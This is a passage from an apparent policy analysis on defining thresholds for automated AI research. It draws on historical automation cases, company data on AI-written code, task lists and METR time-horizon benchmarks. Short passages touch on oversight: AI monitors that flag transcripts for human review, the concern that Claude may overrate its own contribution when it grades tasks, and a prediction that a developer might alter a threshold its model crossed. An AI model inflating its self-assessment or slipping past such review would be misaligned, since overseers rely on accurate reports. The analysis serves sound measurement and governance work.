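Fortran would not have met a fixed-role threshold based on the programmer's job in 1954, because people still had to analyse the problem and decide how to solve it. No compiler could ever have met a threshold based on what people understood as programming at the time, because once a compiler did the translation, people stopped thinking of translation as programming. Parnas concluded that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time. Backus came to describe conventional languages, including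 Fortran, as "really low level languages".

Parnas noticed the same problem in a common definition of AI as the use of computers to solve problems that previously required human intelligence. People in the Middle Ages thought that arithmetic required intelligence. Once people understand how a program solves a problem, they tend to stop calling it AI.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the best-known AI researchers, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Deena Mousa compares that advice with what happened. In 2017 researchers released CheXNet, a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and hundreds of other models followed.

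A threshold that treated reading images as the whole job might have seemed close to being met then. But a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest included supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors and teaching. Even a system that read images perfectly would have covered less than half of their working time. The share is probably much higher for radiologists who now read scans remotely all day, so their jobs might meet the same threshold for automation while those of hospital radiologists do not.

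Test scores also overstated how well the models worked in practice. Accuracy could fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from a different hospital. Most models answered one question about one type of image, so a radiologist would have needed dozens for a day's work.

Radiology has not reached the fixed-role threshold. In 2025, American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 training positions in diagnostic radiology, and radiologists' average income was $520,000, more than 48% higher than in 2015. In November 2026, *Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis* (Siddiqui, 2026) still described a shortage of radiologists and rising numbers of scans.

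About half of US radiologists use AI in some way, according to the AuntMinnie opinion piece *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. It disputes a claim by Mitchell Katz, the head of New York City's public hospitals, that AI could already replace a great many radiologists. In CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, radiologists describe using AI to decide which scans to read first, improve image quality and help summarise reports.

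Radiologists reading CT scans once came close to meeting a threshold of doubled output for a reason unrelated to AI. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and by 98% for CT scans within a year. Anyone using that threshold would have needed a way to separate the effect of AI from that of better equipment.

AI can even slow radiologists down. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), Curtis Langlotz of Stanford explains that radiologists have to check everything a detection program flags to work out which findings are real. This is a new task, much like the one the hypothetical research team takes on when it checks its agents.

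### When each threshold would have triggered

| Occupation | Fixed-task | Fixed-role | Output-based | Would it have been useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | 1890s, 1917 or 1930s, depending on what "can do" means | Not until long after most local operators had gone | Probably at each city's switch to dial | The fixed-task threshold, if it required a machine worth buying |
| Bank tellers | 1970s, if cash handling filled half the day | Not triggered, though jobs later declined | Not by 2004 | None would have predicted the later decline |
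| Programmers | 1957–58 if coding alone filled half the time, otherwise not | Coder: 1957–58, but few held the job. Programmer: not triggered by compilers | 1957–58 | The fixed-task and output-based thresholds, as warnings of faster computing but not of job losses |
| Radiologists | Not triggered for hospital staff, who read images for 36% of their time | Not triggered by November 2026 | Nearly, for CT scans, because of digital images | The fixed-role threshold matched employment but would have given no sign of how much AI could do |

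The fixed-role thresholds were usually the last to trigger, because they required a machine to master the hardest part of the job. A developer using them would have avoided announcing automation too soon, but would have missed large changes along the way. The fixed-task thresholds gave earlier warnings, but only if someone had chosen the tasks and their shares well.

### Whether the pattern carries over to AI

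Tellers, programmers and radiologists stayed employed partly because the machines could not do the remaining work. Programmers using Fortran still had to decide which problem was worth solving, and radiologists using a model that detected pneumonia still had to discuss treatment with surgeons. When a new task appeared, only people did it until someone built a machine that could.

AI that can learn new tasks could break this pattern. If an AI system could learn a task as quickly as a new employee, people's advantage at new tasks might last a few months or never appear. For instance, researchers might move from writing code to checking what AI agents write, but other agents might soon check it just as well.

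The four histories cannot rule this out, because they mostly involve narrow-purpose machines. The radiology evidence up to 2025 also comes largely from single-purpose models. Mousa accepts that models that can handle many tasks, or a sharp rise in AI capabilities, could change the outcome.

Feigenbaum and Gross are more confident that the lessons of the telephone exchange apply generally. They point out that local operators lost their jobs more abruptly than most workers at risk today are likely to. Young women who might once have become operators still found work, many as secretaries or in food service, although existing operators often ended up in lower-paid jobs or none. But this is evidence that people can find work elsewhere in the economy, not that they will remain necessary in the occupation machines have taken over, which matters more for a threshold on AI research.

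The speed of adoption may also differ. Each telephone exchange needed two to three years of preparation, including regulatory approval, new equipment and new telephone numbers. An AI company can give its researchers a new model before anyone outside has seen it.

People who expect the pattern to continue can also give reasons to keep humans involved even if AI learns quickly, such as the need for human judgement. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. That is a good reason to train people, but trained people can still miss errors. In a 2004 trial that Mousa describes, breast-screening specialists who saw computer prompts identified barely half of the cancers, while another group found 68% on the same films without prompts. People may keep the job of checking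 AI even if they contribute less judgement than their employer thinks.

Responsibility is a stronger protection in medicine. American malpractice insurers often cover only scans that a licensed doctor has reviewed, so a hospital may need radiologists even if a model is more accurate. Companies can sometimes take on that responsibility. US regulators allow IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease, to work without a doctor reading the image, and its maker compensates clinics for the system's errors if they followed the rules for using it. AI researchers have less of this protection because they do not need a licence to run or approve an experiment.

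Growing demand kept people busy in three of the four occupations. Banks opened more branches as branches became cheaper, companies did more computing once they had Fortran, and the number of scans per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008 as imaging became faster. AI companies would probably also run more experiments if experiments became cheaper, as far as their computing power allowed. But extra demand creates work for people only if AI cannot do the extra work. Mousa gives the example of Facebook, where machines make 94% of decisions about which content to remove or restrict.

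The case for continued human work is therefore weaker in AI research than in radiology. It depends mostly on whether people keep an advantage in judgement, which a company can test by giving AI each new task as it appears, including checking other AI systems. Continued hiring would not be enough to show that a threshold hasn't been crossed, since General Motors needed its programmers throughout the years when Fortran at least tripled the growth of its computing.

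## What AI researchers and engineers now spend their time on

In 2024, AI researchers could think of an experiment much faster than they could get it to work. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities to describe their projects. All eight said that engineering and debugging took a lot of time, even for those who had moved into planning and management. Six stressed that planning and choosing hypotheses were important, but their descriptions suggested that this work took less time.

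Eight interviews make a thin baseline because they rely on self-reports rather than logged hours, but they do give an idea of how much the job varied. Owen asked what would happen if AI could do a typical implementation task: replacing one component of a model with a different version, then retraining and testing the model. One researcher, who had spent at least a month on such work, said 60% of their time would be automated. Another said it would save hours or days in a project lasting several months. An AI system with this one ability would have passed a threshold of half the working time for the first researcher but made little difference to the second.

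Two of the eight predicted that within five years researchers would describe an experiment in ordinary language and AI agents would write the code and run it. At Anthropic this took about two years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which uses company data up to the second quarter of 2026, reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Claude was still much worse than they were at choosing goals.

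### How much of the code AI writes

Companies often describe the change by the share of code that AI writes, but they do not all count the same code.

| Company | AI's share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2026 | More than 80% | Lines merged into production code that company records attribute to Claude |
| Anthropic, public estimates by its leaders | 90% or more | All code, including scripts and experiments |
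| Anthropic, September 2026 | Over 90% | The company's code contributions |
| Google, most recent figure | 75% | New code across the whole company, which developers then review |

The first two figures come from the same Anthropic article, and the third from Infobae's October 2026 report on a securities filing by the company. The last comes from The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by…*. Google's share was 25% in October 2024, and Anthropic's was in the low single digits before February 2025, when it released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's 80% is a conservative count, because its records leave out some of Claude's code and the rest includes files that other software generated.

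All four figures measure only the writing of code, not how long people spent deciding what it should do or checking that it worked. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of the company's models, comes closer to measuring this other work. It reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, even though AI wrote most of the production code. Both can be true because a person can redirect an agent several times without writing any of the code.

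Google has therefore met a threshold of AI writing three-quarters of new code, but its AI laboratory is nowhere near having AI complete three-quarters of code changes unaided. The 88% is also a share of tasks, with a brief correction in the same category as a day of redesign, so it doesn't measure how many hours people spent.

### Why the amount of code is a poor measure of output

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Infobae, reporting on the filing, put the daily amount per engineer in the third quarter at over 45 times the 2024 level. If the company measured both quarters the same way, code per engineer rose more than fivefold between them. Agents were probably producing much more code for each useful result, since it is hard to believe that engineers became five times as productive in three months.

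Anthropic warns that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by the middle of 2026, so the value of a line of code changed over the period.

Now that code takes less effort to write, people can also take on work they would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. The fixes were useful, but the company did not save four years of an engineer's time, because it would probably never have assigned anyone to the job. Work like this is one reason nobody can infer researcher uplift directly from code volume.

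The eightfold figure also has two baselines. The body of Anthropic's article compares the second quarter with 2024, while the introduction compares it with 2021–2025. Code per engineer was flat until 2024 and rose during 2025, so the longer period has a higher average and the ratio cannot be exactly eight in both cases. Anyone setting an output-based threshold needs to specify the baseline period and whether the threshold compares averages or typical engineers.

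### What staff estimate

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about their output with Claude Mythos Preview, a model then in internal use. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model as they would have without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects respondents would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extra work like the 800 fixes.

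The poll measures output against an imagined present without AI rather than against a past year. In principle that is the right comparison for researcher uplift, but it is hard to make, because an engineer who has used AI every day for a year has to guess how fast they would work without it. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR raised a similar objection to an earlier Anthropic survey, citing its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

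Even an accurate answer would give only the researcher uplift, not the research speed-up for the whole company.

### Directing and checking agents

People who write less code have taken on other tasks. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, held 53 interviews and studied how staff used Claude Code. It concluded that AI was already "radically changing the nature of work" for software developers. By the following spring, one employee had not personally written any code for about five months.

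More recently, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August 2026, the AI agents employees were using interactively worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees responded by doing "meta-work", such as building tools to see what the agents were doing and monitoring chains of agents that passed work to one another.

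The six-to-one ratio does not measure tasks or output. One person can run many agents at once, and an hour of an agent's time may produce a week's worth of work or nothing usable. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that agents are idle for 80% of an interactive session, waiting for a person to reply. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the 80% as the share of delays that come from waiting for a person, which is a weaker claim. Dominguez and Quiroz-Gutierrez both agree with Wilmers and colleagues that human attention is now the bottleneck.

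Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, notes that the study does not discuss whether idle agents matter to the business. Hochstein also compares the findings with research on safety-critical systems from the 1980s, which likewise found that automation created new tasks for people.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. This is one of the few figures that measure how people divide their hours, but it covers the whole company and does not separate meetings about research from other meetings.

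Human code review also became a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, and an automated reviewer now also reads every proposed change. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's public chat service.

AI systems also do most of the checking for dangerous behaviour. Checking agents is a new task for people, but AI systems have been taking over parts of it almost from the start. Automated monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people review only the 50 or so with the highest priority, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report.

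### Who decides what to do next

If people mostly direct agents, how much they contribute depends on which decisions they keep. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and classified each as the user's or Claude's. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counted as finished) and 20% of the execution decisions (such as which files to change and what code to write).

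This measure of tasks counts each decision once, even though choosing the wrong research question could waste a month and choosing the wrong file might waste a minute. The roughly 235,000 users also included managers, lawyers and salespeople, so the split may differ among AI researchers.

The same study found that the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. This is consistent with debugging, which took up so much of the time of Owen's researchers, becoming less of a burden. But the amount of debugging may not have fallen. If the total number of sessions had doubled, there would have been about 15% more debugging sessions than before.

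Anthropic has also tested whether Claude could take over some of the planning. It searched its researchers' sessions from January to March 2026 for moments when someone had pursued what turned out to be a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen the better next step. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

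The test favours the models because Anthropic chose 129 moments when the researcher could have done better. On another 127 moments, when the researcher made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If all of a researcher's decisions fell into these two groups, about two-thirds would have to be in the first group for Mythos Preview to win more than half of the comparisons. The increase from 51% to 64% is better evidence that models are improving at this task than that they have overtaken people.

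Choosing the next step is also a narrower task than choosing the project. In another experiment, published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the strong model's results when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over a combined 800 hours and used roughly $18,000 of computing.

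The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. On a fixed task list with a single entry for "designing experiments", the agents' work would count as a success for AI. A list that separated choosing the problem, deciding how to score it and designing the experiments would show that people still did the first two.

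### Changes in hiring

Dominguez reports that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires over roughly the period when agents spread through the company. Wilmers and colleagues also found that hiring managers had begun to put more emphasis on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical expertise and implementation.

These changes do not prove that AI can do a junior researcher's job. If Anthropic had tripled its technical hiring, a junior share of 9% would be as many people as 27% was before. A fast-growing company may also want experienced people for reasons unrelated to AI. But the change in what managers look for does affect a fixed-role definition. If new employees need more judgement than they did two years ago, "entry-level researcher" now describes a job that is harder for AI to fill.

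### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives the broadest estimate of how much research AI does. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

According to IT之家, Anthropic calculated the figure by sampling about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It organised them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was.

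The grades run from 0 to 5 on a scale Anthropic took from Epoch AI, the research group that published Owen's interviews. At level 4, AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction, with people only supervising. At level 5, it works without human involvement. Claude did not reach level 5 on any of the work Anthropic measured. Epoch AI drew up its own list of just over sixty tasks by reading earlier research and brainstorming, and it asked readers to point out any tasks it had missed or described wrongly.

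The 26% figure measures the share of tasks that AI leads across the whole range of work, while OpenAI's success rates cover only research tasks that its staff hand to agents. Whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold for automated research depends heavily on the level of AI involvement required. More than 90% of the work was at the level of "collaboration" or above, so Anthropic would already have crossed a threshold that requires AI to collaborate on half of its research. It would be only about halfway to a threshold that requires AI to lead half.

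AI's share of the work also depends on how tasks are weighted, just as counting steps and counting hours gave different shares for Fortran. Weighting by hours has a further problem, because a task would count for less as AI took it over. Suppose AI leads one of two tasks, and that task has shrunk from half of the team's time to a tenth. AI's share of the work would be 10% if weighted by current hours, but 50% if weighted by the old hours.

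A list from July 2026 also describes a job that agents had changed. It probably includes tasks that exist only because of agents and leaves out some that people had stopped doing. That makes it a better guide to current work than Owen's interviews, but a poor record of how much of the work AI has taken over since 2024.

Claude did the grading, so the figure would be too high if Claude tends to overrate its own contribution. Researchers who know the work could check for this by grading a sample of the tasks themselves. Outsiders currently have little to compare the figure with, partly because Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence in METR's assessment. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations, give them about as much access as its internal risk assessors have, and have them monitor measures such as this one.

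## Writing the threshold as a fixed list of tasks

Anthropic based its figure of 26% on work from July 2026, and a list drawn up a year later would cover different work. A fixed-task threshold avoids that problem by keeping the same list. Whoever writes one has to choose a date, list the tasks people did then, split any task whose parts AI might take over at different times, set a pass mark for each task, and decide what share of the tasks AI must pass to meet the threshold.

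Epoch AI's June 2026 list, with just over sixty tasks in six categories, is a convenient starting point. Epoch AI wrote it to track automation, so it has ratings but no pass mark, and it doesn't specify what share of tasks would have to pass to meet a threshold.

### Choosing the date and the tasks

The date a list is written determines how much automation has already happened when the count begins. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) shows how quickly that can change. Before June, the company's coding agents worked fewer hours than the people in its research organisation. By mid-August, they did 3.1 days of work for every day of human work. A list written in August might leave out tasks people were still doing in May, and AI might already be able to do many of the tasks it included. If AI can already do 15 of 60 tasks, it has to do only 15 more to reach a threshold of half.

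Official job descriptions are too vague to supply the tasks. The occupation closest to an AI researcher in O*NET, the US government's job database, is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. Here is the one at the top of that list beside an entry from Epoch AI's:

| List | Entry | What a tester would look for |
|---|---|---|
| O*NET | "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software" | Almost anything an AI engineer does |
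| Epoch AI | Monitoring runs: watching training and test runs in progress, catching problems as they appear and getting the run back on course | Whether AI notices that a run has gone wrong and puts it right |

Epoch AI divides its entry further into tasks. The entry is in the category for running things, which also covers keeping computer clusters healthy and the company's public services working. The other categories are deciding what to work on, designing research, building code and datasets, analysing results and communicating them.

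Epoch AI considered arranging the list by stage of model training instead, but tasks such as writing code for experiments would have appeared under several stages. A threshold based on that list would count one ability several times.

### Splitting tasks

Epoch AI split a task whenever AI might take over its parts at very different times. It drew especially fine distinctions among tasks that require research taste, such as deciding whether to try a training recipe at a larger scale, because people disagree about how well AI can do them.

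Splitting a task also changes the score. Suppose AI can do five tasks on a list of ten. If the developer splits one of those five into three, AI can do seven of twelve, or 58%. If the developer instead splits a task that AI cannot do into three, the share falls to five of twelve, or 42%, even though AI's abilities are the same in both cases. The developer should therefore finish splitting tasks before anyone tests a model, and publish the resulting list. Weighting each task by the time people spend on it would make the score less sensitive to splitting, but that time changes as AI takes over tasks.

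### Setting the pass mark and the share

Epoch AI's ratings could serve as pass marks. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1 it is occasionally useful, and at 2 it speeds up parts of the task while a person directs most of the work. At 3 it does large parts of the work, but a person still makes the decisions and combines the parts. A threshold would most naturally require a 4, at which AI leads the task and a person supervises. Epoch AI calls the ratings "quite subjective", and a developer and a regulator could easily disagree about whether a person who steps in twice a day is supervising or collaborating.

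A success rate on examples of the task is easier to check, as long as the threshold specifies whether human help is allowed. OpenAI found that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks overall, they would have succeeded unaided at fewer than 30%. The threshold also has to specify whether a successful test is enough or AI must be doing the task in daily work. The same ambiguity lets people date the automation of telephone switching anywhere from the 1890s to the 1930s.

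Choosing the share of tasks to require is a judgement about how much warning to allow, and the right share can't be calculated. Epoch AI points out that it would depend on which tasks AI has to take over before AI progress becomes self-reinforcing, and some of those tasks may be new. Requiring a minimum in each category would prevent coding alone from triggering the threshold, but the threshold would trigger later. A complete condition might read: "Research is automated when AI can complete, without human help, nine out of ten test examples for at least half of the tasks on the June 2026 list, including a quarter of the tasks in each category."

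### Benchmarks as small frozen lists

A benchmark is a short, fixed list of tasks with the scoring rules built in. METR maintains two of the best known for research work. One is RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems in machine learning. The other is a larger collection that includes the RE-Bench problems and is used to measure "time horizons". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes half of the time.

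METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve for the chance of success, P:

P = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. With a horizon of four hours and β equal to 1, a model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks. The formula does not include the time the model takes.

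A model with a two-hour horizon may always succeed at some two-hour tasks and always fail at others, rather than having an even chance at each. OpenAI's GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. It would have met a two-hour threshold while there were still many two-hour tasks it could not do.

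Benchmarks saturate when models score so high that the test can no longer measure improvement. Most of METR's original tasks took people eight hours or less, and by early 2026 even an expanded set was nearly saturated, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). This made METR's estimates imprecise, as Cotra (2026) describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a safety policy had set its threshold at 40 hours, this test could not have shown whether the model was far below it or well above it. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

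METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, models would reach month-long tasks in a little over seven months, so the new tasks may soon be too easy as well.

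Setting a threshold in hours also assumes that hours measure difficulty consistently. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty for AI barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the effect of errors in the human task times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could be anywhere from about 17 to 92. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Time horizons are therefore better evidence of how fast models are improving than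 of whether a model has passed a particular number of hours.

Anthropic ran into the same limit, stating in 2026 that its most concrete tests of research ability had saturated. If a threshold's pass mark was within such a test's range, AI has met it. But a developer that was relying on the test to distinguish a very capable model from one that could run the research needs another test.

High scores on concrete tests do not show whether AI can do research as a whole. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step up on tasks with verifiable results. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

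### A list that changes with the work

OpenAI measures its agents on whatever tasks its researchers give them. Its November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, sorts these tasks by how long they would take a person.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers chose the tasks in both months, so the March and October figures cover different work.

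The success rate therefore depends on what researchers hand over as well as on how good the agents are. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If researchers handed over only these two kinds of task, and four-fifths were monitoring, the agents would succeed at about 68% of them. If researchers came to trust the agents with harder work, so that serving code made up four-fifths, the rate would drop to about 36% even though the agents were as good as before. Grouping tasks by length reduces this problem but does not remove it, because one three-hour task can be much harder than another.

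The agents may have improved more or less since March than the doubling suggests. OpenAI noted in September that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the progress. Researchers may also have learned which tasks agents do well, which would raise the success rate. OpenAI cautioned that delegation may have changed, and it used an updated method for the comparison.

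The 46% also leaves out the tasks researchers keep for themselves. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output into Epoch AI's categories, high-level planning still made up a minimal fraction in August.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone tried to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of their own working time. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A change in the work cannot explain that difference, since the task was fixed. But we can learn little from one task about the rest of a researcher's job, and the pilot compared two models with each other, not with working unaided.

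OpenAI could combine the two approaches by testing each new model on a fixed sample of the tasks from March as well as on the changing list. The fixed sample would show how much the agents had improved, and the changing list would show how well they did on current work.

### Strengths and weaknesses of a frozen list

An outside reviewer who has the list, the test examples and the pass marks can repeat the test and should get a similar result. A developer would also find it hard to change the threshold quietly, because anyone could compare the old list with the new one, but it could still change the threshold openly. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that if a model technically crossed a company's threshold but seemed harmless, the company would modify the threshold or find another way to ignore the result.

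A fixed list leaves out new tasks, such as the hypothetical team's work directing and checking agents. It may also include work that AI never needs to do. Epoch AI's example is writing a memo to summarise findings, which may be unnecessary if AI systems have other ways of communicating. Its more serious warning is that future AI may make progress in ways that do not resemble human research. A list based on how people work would then "completely miss the action", and progress could accelerate while the score hardly changed.

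Conversely, the score can be high while research still moves at a human pace. OpenAI describes research as a process in which failure at any step can hold up the rest, and expects the least automatable tasks to become the important bottlenecks. If AI could do 57 of 60 tasks, it would score 95%. But if one of the other three was deciding which results to trust, every project might have to wait for a person. A developer could guard against this by naming a few essential tasks that AI must pass whatever its overall score, though the developer would have to guess in advance which tasks are essential.

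Tests also favour work that is easy to score. METR's time-horizon tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check, and METR acknowledges that they are "cleaner" than most real work. METR found that AI performance dropped substantially when the work was assessed as a whole instead of scored automatically.

Training reinforces the bias because the tasks that are easiest to test are often the ones that models learn soonest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because computers can check the answers. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. Models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff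 found none of the tests clearly useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Evidence from ordinary work also suggests that test scores overstate practical ability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index of model capabilities.

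*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at an 80% success rate, the task lengths implied by benchmarks are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. These ratios are uncertain, partly because Naam infers the benchmark lengths from a general index of capabilities. But even if the ratios were ten times too large, benchmarks would still overstate the length of tasks AI can handle at work by a factor of three or four.

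### The case for using it as an early warning

Most of these faults matter less if the threshold is meant to start preparations rather than certify that AI has replaced researchers. If the list favours easily scored tasks, AI will tend to reach the threshold early, which leaves time to build safeguards. Epoch AI and METR are both concerned that progress could accelerate sharply well before full automation.

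A threshold can also trigger too early. If it requires expensive safeguards long before anyone needs them, the developer has a reason to ignore it, and people may take the next warning less seriously. The obligations it triggers should therefore be worth meeting even if the warning is premature, such as checking whether oversight is adequate, giving outside reviewers access and preparing a replacement for the old list. Stopping development would require stronger evidence than a score on a task list.

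Even a list that would normally trigger early might not trigger at all if AI advances by methods unlike human research. To detect such advances, a developer would have to measure the pace of research directly.

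## Measuring speed-up when people change which tasks they do

A developer that wants to measure the pace of research directly could start by asking whether AI has made its own staff twice as productive. Once staff change how they spend their time, the answer depends on whether the developer measures the speed-up on the work they used to do or on the work they do now. For example, a researcher who can get code written in minutes will probably ask for more of it.

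### One researcher and three answers

Suppose a researcher spends five hours on coding and five hours on other work. AI then makes coding ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the other work. The same workload now takes half an hour of coding and five hours of other work, or 5.5 hours. The speed-up is 10 divided by 5.5, or about 1.82.

But the researcher still works ten hours and, we assume, still splits them evenly. Five hours of coding now produce as much code as 50 hours did before. Without AI, the new workload would have taken 55 hours instead of ten, so the speed-up is 5.5.

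Neither number is the researcher uplift, which is the increase in useful output. The researcher now produces ten times as much code and the same amount of everything else, so the uplift depends on how much the extra code is worth. Economists often answer such questions with a Cobb-Douglas production function, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a power that reflects its importance. If coding and other work matter equally, the function is

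output = √(code × other work)

and ten times the code gives √10, or 3.16, times the output.

Whether this researcher meets a twofold threshold therefore depends on how the threshold is worded. The claim "Our researchers can finish their January 2025 workload in half the time" is false, because the ratio is only 1.82. "Our researchers produce twice as much useful work" is true, with a ratio of 3.16, and so is "Last month's work would have taken our researchers twice as long without AI", with a ratio of 5.5.

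### Old and new baskets

Statisticians face the same problem when they measure the cost of living. If beef becomes expensive and shoppers switch to chicken, the measured inflation rate depends on which shopping basket the statisticians price. A Laspeyres index uses the basket from before the switch, and a Paasche index uses the one from after it.

In research, the baskets contain tasks and the prices are hours. METR (2026) borrows the theory of price indices to define what it calls uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks:

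old-basket speed-up = Σ t_0 x_0 / Σ t_1 x_0

new-basket speed-up = Σ t_0 x_1 / Σ t_1 x_1

Here t_0 is the time a task takes without AI, and t_1 is the time it takes with AI. People did the task x_0 times before AI and do it x_1 times now. Σ sums over all tasks. Both formulas divide hours without AI by hours with AI, and they differ only in whether they use the task counts from before AI or the current ones.

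The researcher uplift normally lies between the two. With AI, our researcher could do the old mix of work in 5.5 hours, or 1.82 times as much of everything in ten hours. If they choose a different mix, they presumably think it is worth at least as much, so the uplift is at least 1.82. Before AI, the researcher could have done 1/5.5 as much of everything in today's mix. They preferred the old mix, so the old output must have been worth at least 1/5.5 of today's, and the uplift is at most 5.5.

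*Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves this result assuming that people choose the most valuable mix of tasks and that doing twice as much of every task produces twice the value. The result also requires people to know where AI helps them. If they misjudge that, or use AI now to learn skills for later, the order of the measures can reverse.

The gap between the measures widens as AI improves. The table keeps the even split of hours and varies only how much faster AI makes coding. METR works through the cases where AI speeds up coding by a factor of two and by a factor of five, for an engineer who divides the day between documents and code.

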